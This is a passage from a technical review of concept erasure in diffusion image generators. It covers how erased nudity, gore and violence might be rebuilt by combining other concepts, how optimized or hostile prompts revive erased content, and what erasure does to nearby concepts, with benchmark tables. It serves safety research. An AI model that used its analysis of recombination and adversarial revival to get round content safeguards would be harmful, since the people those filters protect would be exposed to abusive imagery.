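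For closed-form edits, one can prove this in a simple case. Suppose that the vector for the combination is the sum of the vectors $v_a$ and $v_b$, and that the edited matrix $W$ treats each of these exactly as the original matrix $W_0$ did. Then

$$W(v_a+v_b)=Wv_a+Wv_b=W_0v_a+W_0v_b=W_0(v_a+v_b),$$

and the combination passes through the edited layer unchanged. Real text encoders don't simply add vectors, since a word's vector depends on its context. A developer can therefore add a sentence that describes the combination to the list of targets, but this covers only that description and similar ones. Fine-tuning can change the network's nonlinear layers, so it could learn a broader exception if the training included both the combination and its parts. Nie and colleagues attempt this with a loss that makes the combination less likely while holding its parts in place.

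### When adding doesn't work

Recombination would be less of a threat if simply adding the concepts' scores often failed. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why it can fail. The first is that adding noise to the pictures breaks the simple relationship between the scores, even if the model has learned each concept perfectly. For example, if two bell curves have the same center, variances of 0.1 and 10, and a weight of one half each, the correct combination has a variance of about 0.2, but sampling with the added scores gives a variance of 1.

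The other reason is that the model's predictions are unreliable for unfamiliar pictures. If a typical picture of the combination is very unusual for each concept alone, the model has trained on little like it. In experiments by Soiffer and colleagues, this error often did more harm than the approximation, and a method designed to correct the approximation made this error worse. They conjecture that in some such cases, no technique applied during generation can efficiently produce the right pictures from an ordinary diffusion model.

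*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a condition under which adding scores provably works. Roughly, each concept must affect its own part of the picture and leave the rest unchanged. A couch and a painting on the wall above it nearly meet this condition. When the condition doesn't hold, adding scores can fail badly. One attempt to combine up to nine objects often produced a picture with no objects at all.

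Trained networks show a similar pattern. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tested whether models trained on CLEVR could draw more objects than any training picture contained. The models that succeeded, unlike those that failed, based each part of their prediction on only a few pixels and a few of the requested conditions. When Bradley imposed this property on one of the failed models, it succeeded too.

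By this standard, a knife on a table next to a person should be easy to compose. A wound should be harder, because it has to alter the person's skin.

### What models learn to combine

An ordinary generator receives the whole prompt at once and has to learn during training how to combine the concepts in it. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this with pictures of a single shape, either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. They trained a U-Net diffusion model on 5,000 pictures covering four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and three others that each changed one of its properties. Instead of text, the model received three digits specifying the shape, color and size.

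The model learned the training combinations first. At around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it began to get the color right in new combinations one step away from the training set. At around epoch 40, it rather suddenly got the small blue triangle right, two steps away.

Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple model. If a combination needs $n$ separate abilities, and the model has a probability $p$ of acquiring each one in a given time step, the probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

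$$P(n)=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n .$$

A model with a 50 percent chance of having each of three abilities has only a 12.5 percent chance of having all three. If the chance for each is 90 percent, the chance of having all three is 73 percent. The same multiplication should help with erasure. If a picture needs a certain element, and the edited model draws it only one time in ten, the picture will fail at least nine times in ten.

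Some training sets prevented the model from separating the properties at all. In one test, every small shape in training was blue and the only blue triangle was small. When asked for certain kinds of circle it had not seen, the model drew small triangles, and further training on one of the missing combinations did not fix this. On photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, labeled by gender, hair color and smile, the model again tended to take longer to produce new combinations that were further from the training set, with an exception. Okawa and colleagues caution against applying their conclusions directly to large generators.

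Later experiments agree that recombination is possible and show what it depends on:

- *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) also trained models on four of the eight combinations in CelebA. New combinations worked better when the training objective was continuous, as in diffusion, than when the model filled in discrete image tokens. They also worked better when the labels described the constituents fully.
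- Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that the number of different combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of pictures. A little of everything was better than a lot of a few combinations.
- *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports evidence that the distribution a diffusion model learns already encodes combinations it has never seen. The test covered only new combinations of known constituents.

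Models have much more trouble going beyond the concepts they learned than combining them. When Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, it could draw circles with radii up to about 24 pixels but failed from 27 pixels on. A model trained on pictures of two to seven objects drew the right number only 52.5 percent of the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine. So although a generator can combine familiar things in new ways, it can't be relied on to invent a visual feature it has never seen.

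All these experiments withhold the combination from training, which in one respect makes their task harder than an edited generator's. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on pictures that included nudity and gore, so its weights contain whatever it learned about how the parts of such images fit together. Even if the model were poor at inventing combinations, it could still produce these unless the edit removed what it had learned. So when toy models fail to combine concepts, that is only weak evidence that an edited Stable Diffusion is safe.

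### How far nudity, gore and violence are compositions

These experiments used shapes, faces and simple objects. None measured how well a generator can rebuild nudity, gore or violence, so the ranking below is analysis, not an experimental finding.

Explicit nudity is the hardest of the three to build from other concepts. A model trained only on pictures of clothed people would learn skin, shoulders and poses, but not what genitals look like. The results on sizes and counts suggest that it would not generate them correctly. Weakening a model's concepts of a few such body parts could therefore prevent explicit pictures without affecting how it generates most of the body. Jiang and colleagues found features for separate body parts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is at least compatible with this. The approach would work less well for partial nudity, because bare backs and bellies also belong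 in pictures of swimmers.

Gore combines a body with blood and wounds. The model has to learn the texture of torn flesh somewhere, but blood has closer substitutes. A model that had lost both torn flesh and blood could still draw red paint on a person, and many viewers would take the result for gore.

Violence is often a relation between ordinary people and objects. A beating with a stick contains no distinctively violent concept to weaken, so preventing the picture would require teaching the model an exception for that combination, or blocking the prompt or the finished picture. But Liu and colleagues' method was worst at combining relations, and they found that GLIDE and DALL-E 2 also failed to follow spatial relations. Violence may therefore have the most easily available parts but be the hardest of the three to assemble accurately.

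Existing erasure results don't fully match this ranking, since most of the methods Chen and colleagues compared removed a larger share of violence than of nudity. The I2P prompts were not written to describe violence through its parts, but composability still can't be the only factor in how well a method does on such a test.

Named styles and people also have parts, as the Superman example shows, but a reconstruction of them has to be closer to the original. A prompt can ask for a tall man with a beard and a stovepipe hat, but words can't specify the exact proportions of Abraham Lincoln's face, and a different man in the same hat doesn't count as Lincoln. Any naked adult, however, counts as nudity, and any beating counts as violence. Styles are somewhere in between, because thick, swirling brushstrokes may look enough like Van Gogh's to satisfy a viewer. Recombination should therefore threaten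 the erasure of broad categories more than the erasure of particular people.

### Erased objects and their variants

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation) that tests part of the argument on ordinary objects. It covers 79 objects in 11 groups, such as vehicles and furniture, and leaves out people. Adding sizes, colors and materials to each object, as in "small red wooden car", gives 5,056 prompts. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt with each of six edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

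The table shows their results in percent, measured with CLIP. The first column of figures shows how often the erased concept or one of its variants still appeared. The third shows how often vehicles appeared for prompts such as "car" or "red car" after the method had erased "vehicle". The last shows how often, for prompts with two objects such as a blue couch and a potted plant, the other object took on the attribute meant for the erased one. SPM is a method that adds small adapters to the network.

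| Model | Erased concept and variants | Other concepts kept | Vehicles after erasing "vehicle" | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 | 95.7 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 94.2 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 95.4 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 91.6 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 94.8 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 94.0 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 93.2 | 60.0 |

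Erasing "vehicle" barely affected cars and bicycles. In seven of the 11 groups, all six methods left members of the group in more than 80 percent of pictures, and the lowest share for any group was 57 percent. The methods changed the response to the general word without removing the things it refers to. The same could happen with "violence", which is also a general word for many particular scenes.

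The results for variants are more surprising, because "red bird" still contains the word "bird". After "bird" was erased, models often still generated birds when prompted with "red bird", and the more a prompt differed from the erased phrase, the more often the object returned. This is stronger evidence that the edits are narrow than that models rebuild erased objects from other concepts, since a model doesn't have to rebuild a target that the prompt names.

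The misplaced attributes show that constituent concepts still affect the image after the edit. When a method removed the couch from "a blue couch and a potted plant", the model still responded to "blue" and could apply it to the plant. The unedited model made this kind of mistake too, but 17 to 26 percentage points less often.

This explanation depends on the model keeping the component concepts, but the edits did not reliably preserve them. Accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent, and it fell most for those closest to the erased concept. Erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair. Such damage could also accidentally prevent the model from combining some concepts to rebuild erased content.

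Saha and colleagues also tried erasing an object together with all 63 of its variants. Erasing the variants one at a time worked better than erasing them all at once, which could still leave couches and teddy bears in the pictures. This approach is feasible when the variants come from a fixed list of sizes, colors and materials, but there is no such list of ways to describe a fight.

### Disturbing the guidance or lowering the likelihood

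Whether a model can still rebuild an erased concept from others depends on how the edit changed the model. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two possibilities. An edit can interfere with guidance, so that prompting with the concept's name produces something else even though the model can still draw the concept. Or it can make pictures of the concept improbable in general, which the abstract of the paper's conference version describes as lowering their "unconditional likelihood", meaning their likelihood without any prompt.

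The product formula shows why the difference matters when a prompt combines concepts. Disturbing the guidance changes $p(c\mid x)$ for the erased concept $c$, but a prompt made up of other concepts doesn't use that factor. Lowering the likelihood changes $p(x)$, which is a factor in every combination. An edit that lowered $p(x)$ for violent pictures would therefore also affect prompts that describe violence through its parts, without having to handle each wording separately. In a real network, the predictions with and without a prompt share weights but are separate outputs, so training one doesn't change the other by exactly the amount the formula implies.

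Lu and colleagues compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three artists' styles. Three of the methods have not yet appeared in this report. Gradient ascent trains the model to be less likely to produce pictures of the target. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the target back and trains the model against them. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept.

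| Method | Target, ordinary prompts | Target, optimized inputs | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work on ordinary prompts, but they differ when tested with optimized inputs. After erasure with UCE or ESD-x, which edit only cross-attention, these inputs could still make the model draw the target in about two thirds of cases or more. The methods that best resisted optimized inputs also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent, the model almost never drew the target, but it drew unrelated concepts correctly only about half the time.

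Lu and colleagues also had the unedited model run the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, then had the edited models finish the pictures. The erased target appeared in 62 percent of the finished pictures with UCE, 45 percent with RECE, 21 percent with STEREO and 3 percent with gradient ascent. STEREO looks less thorough here than it did on optimized inputs. The test is relevant to composition because the early steps lay out the scene. If other words in a prompt can produce a similar layout, a model that can finish the picture doesn't need the erased name.

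As the erasure got stronger, models treated with gradient ascent or Task Vector tended to settle on one consistent substitute for the target, while those treated with ESD produced a variety of unrelated pictures. Lu and colleagues take the consistent substitutes as a sign that guidance still worked but led to the nearest picture that remained likely. They stress that the division isn't absolute, since some methods resembled one type in one test and the other type in another.

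The study excludes violence, giving it as an example of an abstract concept that would need separate work. Lowering the likelihood of violent images could also do the most damage, because a picture of a beating differs only slightly from many pictures of people that a developer would want to keep.

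## What erasing nudity does to the people and scenes that should remain

Pictures of a naked man and a clothed man can share the same face, pose and room. Editing an image generator to prevent the naked picture may therefore spoil the clothed one. Tests with everyday captions could easily miss this damage.

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 17 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, measuring erasure on 200 I2P prompts for nudity. To test content closer to the erased concept, they had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and scored the new pictures with a model that answers questions about images. They also used prompts unrelated to nudity, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", from T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, two benchmarks that test whether a model gets colors, positions and counts right.

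The table shows 11 of the 17 methods. The third and fourth columns give the change from the unedited model, and the composition score is the average on T2I-CompBench++. EraseDiff and Scissorhands are designed to remove the influence of particular training data. ResAlign is designed to keep a concept erased even if someone fine-tunes the model later. It has one version that favors safety and one that favors image quality. ACE is also meant to stop users from adding the concept to existing pictures.

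| Method | Nudity erased (%) | Neutralized prompts (% change) | Composition (% change) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | – | – | 17.9 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | −92.7 | −83.7 | 73.1 |
| Scissorhands | 100 | −80.6 | −63.2 | 49.5 |
| SalUn | 100 | −74.4 | −48.2 | 23.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | −64.5 | −36.6 | 18.5 |
| ResAlign (safety) | 100 | −41.4 | −5.7 | 18.7 |
| ResAlign (quality) | 100 | −11.4 | −2.8 | 18.5 |
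| ACE | 99.5 | −14.7 | 0.0 | 18.3 |
| UCE | 93.5 | −1.8 | +1.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0 | −9.2 | −10.5 | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5 | −36.6 | −16.6 | 18.8 |
| SPM | 59.0 | −2.9 | +0.4 | 18.0 |

Some of the perfect erasure scores mean little. Komaei Koma and colleagues point out that a model that produced only black images would also score 100 percent, and a few of the edited models come close to that. SalUn and Scissorhands often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, whatever the prompt. EraseDiff tended to put a generic figure in the center. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) separately reports how often nudity erasure leaves no recognizable person in the image.

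AdvUnlearn is the more worrying case because the usual check, FID on everyday captions, would have missed the damage. Its FID is close to the unedited model's, yet it lost almost two thirds of its score on the neutralized prompts. The FID test uses captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) mentions that AdvUnlearn's training protects images for COCO captions, so the test mostly checks what the method was designed to protect. A good FID is therefore poor evidence that a model can still draw the people in prompts close to nudity.

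### Colors, positions and counts

The damage also reached prompts without any people. On GenEval, the unedited model drew a single requested object correctly 93 percent of the time and two objects together 35 percent of the time. Two-object accuracy fell to 27 percent after UCE, 24 percent after ESD and 20 percent after AdvUnlearn, while single-object accuracy stayed at 93 percent for UCE and at least 90 percent for the other two. The edited models could still draw individual objects but were worse at combining them, a problem related to the misplaced colors that Saha and colleagues saw after erasing objects.

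The averages in the table hide changes in individual scores. ACE's overall composition score did not change, but its score for the position of objects fell by 31 percent and its score for textures rose by 9 percent. UCE's position score fell by 22 percent and its shape score rose by 16 percent. Komaei Koma and colleagues suggest that concepts share parts of cross-attention, so removing one disturbs the structure that ties attributes to objects. They did not test this explanation.

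Some of the percentage losses look worse than they are because Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a weak model to begin with. It placed objects correctly in only 3.3 percent of GenEval's position tests, so UCE's 38.5 percent loss on those tests is a drop to 2 percent.

### A tendency and its exceptions

Komaei Koma and colleagues report that strong erasure tends to come with heavy damage, but they also call the damage to composition "neither uniform nor inevitable". Their figures support both statements. Across all 17 methods, the rank correlation between the amount of nudity erased and the loss on neutralized prompts is about 0.6, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. The six methods with perfect erasure account for nearly all of that correlation, which is about zero among the other 11. MACE erased less nudity than UCE and did far more damage, while the quality version of ResAlign erased all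 the nudity with a loss of 11 percent.

Other measurements show the same tendency and similar exceptions. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), SalUn reduced the total nudity count on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 406 to 5 with an FID of 48, and SPM reduced it to 123 with an FID of 20. But ESD did better than SPM on both measures, with a count of 83 and an FID of 17.7.

The trade-off is easier to see when researchers vary the strength of a single method. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits cross-attention but restricts the change to directions that everyday captions hardly use. The tightest restriction left 178 detections of exposed body parts, down from 560 in the unedited model, with an FID of 31.3. The standard version left 116 with an FID of 34.9, and the loosest left 54 with an FID of 40.3. A developer using one method probably faces a trade-off, though switching to a better method could improve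 both results.

The erasure figures in *Erasure or Erosion?* also come from ordinary prompts, which favors methods that make narrow edits. UCE erased 93.5 percent of the nudity on those prompts, but in *Empty SPACE* it still produced nudity in 65 percent of images from one set of hostile prompts. AdvUnlearn trains against hostile prompts, so some of the damage it does may come from building a resistance that the 200 prompts don't measure. The same could be true of ResAlign's safety version, which appears to add nothing in the table because both versions had already reached 100 percent.

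### Damage after erasing styles and objects

If nudity were unusually entangled with other content, erasing it should harm similar concepts more than erasing a style or an object does. Amara and colleagues measured this harm for styles and objects with the EraseBench benchmark. They erased an artist such as Van Gogh and tested artists with similar styles, such as Cézanne, or erased "cat" and tested "tiger". They used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the requested concept.

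Five of their methods also appear in *Erasure or Erosion?*, so the results can be roughly compared. The table shows the percentage of the unedited model's score that each method lost.

| Method | Neutralized prompts, after erasing nudity | Similar artists, after erasing an artist | Similar objects, after erasing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Receler | 4 | 67 | 23 |
| ESD | 9 | 42 | 22 |
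| MACE | 37 | 29 | 22 |
| AdvUnlearn | 65 | 60 | 24 |

Erasing nudity doesn't stand out as especially damaging. Only MACE and AdvUnlearn have their largest loss in the nudity column. Receler did little damage when it erased nudity, but when it erased an artist's style, it made two thirds of the similar artists' pictures unrecognizable. The columns use different metrics, so small differences between them mean nothing, and CLIP recognized the right artist in only 69 percent of the unedited model's pictures. Still, the figures are evidence that a named style can't always be removed cleanly. An artist's name may be easy to find in the network, but removing it can badly damage pictures in similar artists' styles.

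UCE looks best in all three columns, partly because it erases less. In Amara and colleagues' tests, CLIP still recognized the erased object in 42 percent of UCE's pictures, compared with 8 percent for Receler. Recognition tests can also miss visual flaws. After UCE erased "cat", its pictures of similar animals scored 72 for freedom from visual flaws on a model trained on human ratings, down from 88 and no better than the scores for MACE and AdvUnlearn. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also tended to prefer those from the unedited model. UCE's pictures for the neutralized nudity prompts could likewise have distorted hands or faces despite its small loss there, since answers to questions about a picture's contents may not reflect such flaws.

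Amara and colleagues then tried to protect the neighbors by adding them to the list of concepts to keep. When they erased "cat" and added animals such as "tiger" and "panther" to the list, pictures of the similar animals improved, but cats began to come back. The invented "swimwear" example has the same conflict, and protecting ordinary people from an edit against nudity could likewise bring nudity back.

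### How far the damage spreads

To map the damage, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, chose 25 object classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept $c$ at a time and measured the effect on every class $x$:

$$\Delta(c,x)=G_0(x)-G_c(x).$$

Here $G_0(x)$ is the share of 500 pictures from the original model for which a classifier ranks $x$ among its top five labels, and $G_c(x)$ is the same share after erasing $c$. The strong effects stayed within groups. Erasing "English springer" damaged other dogs but had little effect on most vehicles and instruments. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small bell tower), which almost every edit damaged. The original model already drew both poorly, so a concept may be fragile because the model learned it poorly, even if it has little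 to do with the target.

Erasing one concept could also hurt a second concept more than erasing the second hurt the first. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't fully predict the damage.

The choice of anchor mattered too. Bui and colleagues redirected each target to seven anchors. A synonym did the least damage but was also the least effective at erasing the target. An unrelated concept did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best anchor was a closely related concept that was not a synonym, such as another breed of spaniel for "English springer".

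The closed-form edit helps explain this. It shifts a neighbor $x$ by $(c^Tx)\,W_0(a-c)$, so the damage depends on the distance between the target $c$ and its anchor $a$. For vectors of length one,

$$\|a-c\|=\sqrt{2-2\,a^Tc}.$$

An anchor with a similarity of 0.9 to the target is 0.45 away from it, and one with no similarity is 1.41 away. If $W_0$ stretches both differences equally, the closer anchor moves every neighbor about a third as far as the other. For a prompt about a naked man, a prompt about a clothed man should therefore be a safer anchor than the empty prompt, which also does nothing to make the model draw a man.

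Bui and colleagues built a method, AGE, that looks for such anchors automatically. With $\theta^*$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones, it solves

$$\min_\theta\,\max_a\ \Big[\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\|^2\Big].$$

Training minimizes both terms, while the search for $a$ maximizes them. The first term steers the search away from synonyms of the target, because their original output is too similar to the target's. The second favors concepts that the edit disturbs, which are usually closely related to the target.

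When AGE erased five of ten object classes, the classifier still recognized the other five in 95.6 percent of pictures, down from 97.6 percent before the edit. That figure was 56.1 percent after ESD and 49.5 percent after UCE. When AGE erased nudity, its search moved through anchors such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". AGE left exposed body parts in 1.5 percent of I2P images, compared with 2.4 percent for ESD. AGE also had a better FID than ESD.

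Even a good anchor did not always separate the erased classes from similar ones. Bui and colleagues erased all 25 classes at once, using a hand-picked list of possible anchors, and tested whether similar classes survived. AGE preserved similar buildings in 95 percent of pictures, but the erased buildings still appeared 75 percent of the time. With dogs, it preserved 99 percent of the similar animals and left the erased breeds in only 8 percent. The buildings may have been harder to separate because they share parts, as may have happened with "church", and naked and clothed people have at least as much in common.

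### What happens to the rest of the prompt

When a prompt names an erased concept, the user may also want the harmless rest of the prompt drawn. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger". A model that can no longer draw Mickey Mouse should still draw someone eating a burger. In one of the paper's pictures, removing Iron Man from a lakeside scene also removed the fireworks he was watching.

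Ren and colleagues measure this by generating a picture from the full prompt and using CLIP to score how well it matches the harmless part. Fifteen people compared pairs of these pictures, and their preferences agreed with the metric 87 percent of the time. For almost every method and kind of concept, the score was lower than on entirely harmless prompts. Some of that gap would probably exist even if erasure did no damage, since the full prompt asks for something that the harmless part doesn't mention.

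MACE lost the most. Ren and colleagues suspect the cause is its masks, which focus training on the region of the target and neglect the rest of the picture. When they removed styles with MACE, they left out the masks, and the scores stayed good. The masks may also explain MACE's large loss on the neutralized nudity prompts, in which case the loss is due more to the method than to nudity.

It is harder to say what should remain of a prompt about nudity. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) runs a similar test for celebrities, styles and characters but leaves out sexual and violent content because it tends to influence the whole prompt. Ren and colleagues removed the harmful parts of such prompts by hand, and they report separate scores for nudity and characters on DPO-Diffusion, another diffusion model. When SDD, a fine-tuning method, was used to erase nudity, the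 harmless part of the prompts scored 0.057 lower than harmless prompts did. For copyrighted characters, the gap was 0.074. The harmless part therefore seems to survive the removal of nudity about as well as the removal of a character. But the prompts differed, and a phrase such as "dancing in the rain" doesn't require a person in the image.

### Nudity and names under the same methods

None of these studies directly compares the side effects of erasing nudity with those of erasing a celebrity. That would require making both edits with the same method, then using one metric to score images of ordinary people after the first edit and images of other celebrities after the second.

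Ren and colleagues applied the same ten erasure methods to six kinds of content on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including nudity, celebrities and a broad category of harm that covers violence, suicide and harassment. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector still found the content. Each category had its own detector, so small differences between categories mean little.

| Method | Harm | Nudity | Celebrities | Characters | Objects |
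|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.8 | 81.0 | 94.1 | 97.0 | 93.4 |
| ESD | 50.7 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| UCE | 53.6 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| SLD | 31.4 | 41.7 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| SPM | 76.9 | 80.3 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 50.3 |
| SDD | 20.2 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 17.4 |

Most methods removed celebrities more completely than nudity, though SDD did the opposite. SPM removed almost no nudity. ESD and UCE left far more harmful content than nudity, whereas Chen and colleagues found that most methods removed violence at least as well as nudity. Both results can be right, because Chen and colleagues looked for five keywords, while the harm category here is much wider.

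There is less evidence on damage. Ren and colleagues compared FID after removing nudity and after removing a character. Most methods gave similar results, but MACE and SDD were noticeably worse when the target was nudity. In a separate test, they checked 44 celebrities the models should still have been able to draw after others were removed. Removing one celebrity did little harm with any method except ESD. Removing ten with ESD or UCE made the model much worse at drawing the rest.

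Bui and colleagues also erased "nudity", "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh" and "gun" in the same way and scored the results with the same metric. All four edits did little damage except to the two fragile classes. But the researchers tested only the 25 kinds of objects and buildings, so they could not have noticed if the model had become worse at drawing people.

Wei and colleagues used six methods to erase nudity and violence together, and then to erase Van Gogh's style. With three of the methods, the CLIP score on content to be kept fell more after erasing nudity and violence than after erasing the style, and the other three showed the reverse. With UCE, the score fell by 2.4 points after erasing nudity and violence and by 1.3 after erasing the style. With ESD, it fell by 1.2 and 1.7. The style test was probably harder, since it used other art, which is close to Van Gogh's, while the test for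 nudity and violence used everyday captions.

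## Erasing a combination while keeping its parts

A picture of a child is harmless, and so is a picture of a glass of wine, but a developer may not want a model to draw the child drinking the wine. Erasing "child" or "wine" would prevent the picture, but the model would lose a useful concept. Nie and colleagues call the alternative concept combination erasing. They define a combination as several concepts joined by "and",

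$$m=c_1\wedge c_2\wedge\dots\wedge c_k ,$$

and a theme as the subject that several such combinations share. "Kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer" both belong to the theme of underage drinking. The edited model should be much less likely to draw the theme and almost as good as before at drawing everything else, including children and wine.

Even after a developer erases the name "Superman", a model may still draw a lookalike in blue tights and a red cape, so the developer has to target the look itself. Nie and colleagues erased "a young man wears blue tights" to prevent Superman lookalikes and "a strong man with a black bat" to prevent Batman ones. The resemblance disappeared in the few pictures they show. They did not measure the effect on pictures of ballet dancers and cyclists, who also wear blue tights.

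*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes the same problem with an ordinary object. Some edited models no longer drew a horse when the prompt named one, but still drew one when the prompt contained only words that usually accompany horses. Stronger methods prevented this but visibly damaged images of donkeys and zebras. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) examines harmless things that appear alongside a target, such as the person in "a photo of a nude person". Existing methods often removed these too. For instance, erasing Van Gogh also removed stars.

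### How CoGFD works

CoGFD, the method that Nie and colleagues propose, first makes a list of combinations that express the theme and then fine-tunes the model against them. The list comes from two copies of GPT-4:

1. The developer enters a theme and one combination, such as "kids drink wine".
2. One copy of GPT-4 splits the combination into "kid", "drink" and "wine". It lists other combinations that mean the same or follow from it, such as "minor imbibes wine", and related words for each part, such as "toddler" for "kid".
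3. The other copy checks the answer and requests corrections until it finds no more errors.
4. The program picks one of the new combinations at random, repeats the process and adds the results to the list.

When checking the first copy's list for underage drinking, the second copy changed "youth drinks beverage" to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". Without that correction, the fine-tuning would have discouraged pictures of teenagers drinking lemonade.

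The fine-tuning relies on a measure of how far the edited model's response to a prompt $p$ has moved from the original model's:

$$D(p)=\sum_{t\ \text{early}}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,p,t)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. For each combination $m$ with parts $c_1,\dots,c_k$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}D(c_i)\Big).$$

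The term with $D(m)$ shrinks as the response to the combination moves away from its original value, and the other term grows if the response to any part changes. Training therefore mainly changes how the parts interact and leaves each part's own contribution nearly intact.

The exponentials limit how far the parts can move, but not how far the combination can. Nie and colleagues set $\alpha=0.1$, and every $D$ is zero before training, so the loss starts at $0.1+0.9=1$. Moving away from the combination can lower it by at most 0.1. The term for the parts starts at 0.9 and exceeds 1 once their total distance is greater than $\ln(1/0.9)\approx0.105$, so the parts can't move further than that while the loss stays below its starting value.

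The loss contains no anchor, so it doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of a child drinking wine. It also protects only single parts, so it doesn't directly protect a child drinking milk or an adult drinking wine, each of which shares two of the three parts with the target.

### Why the early steps matter

The sum in $D$ covers only early denoising steps, because these set the composition of the picture. Nie and colleagues tested this choice on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by training at different noise levels, from 0 (least noise) to 1,000 (most). They tried to erase combinations of an object and a painting style. The table shows the CLIP scores. A good method lowers the score for combinations but preserves it for single concepts.

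| Noise levels used in training | Erased combinations | Single concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 0–250 | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| 250–500 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 500–750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 750–1,000 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 990–1,000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

Training on the noisiest quarter lowered the score for combinations by almost 11 points and the score for single concepts by less than 2. Training on only the noisiest 1 percent worked nearly as well. The earliest steps of generation therefore seem to determine whether two things will appear together.

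Erasing a combination also damages its parts more if the loss does not protect them. When CoGFD did not split combinations into parts, the score for combinations fell slightly further, to 20.77, but the score for single concepts dropped to 25.02.

### Cats, sketches and underage drinking

In a larger test, Nie and colleagues erased 100 combinations of ten objects and ten styles, such as a cat in sketch style. They trained the model with each method until a classifier recognized neither the object nor the style in pictures of the target. They checked whether the model could still draw the object in other styles and use the style for other objects. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. The Forget-Me-Not method reduces the attention given to the target.

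| Method | Same object in other styles | Same style on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

CoGFD leads the best competitor by only two or three points in each column, less than the variation between combinations. Its main advantage is that it does well in both columns. SalUn kept the cats but lost the sketch style, while Forget-Me-Not did more damage to the objects. Both methods partly erased the combination by erasing one of its parts. CoGFD also did little harm to images from everyday captions, with an FID of 14.9 compared with 14.6 for the unedited model.

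These results and the CLIP scores above show that a model can lose a combination and keep its parts, at least when the parts are an object and a style. Underage drinking differs because it depends on what the child is doing with the glass.

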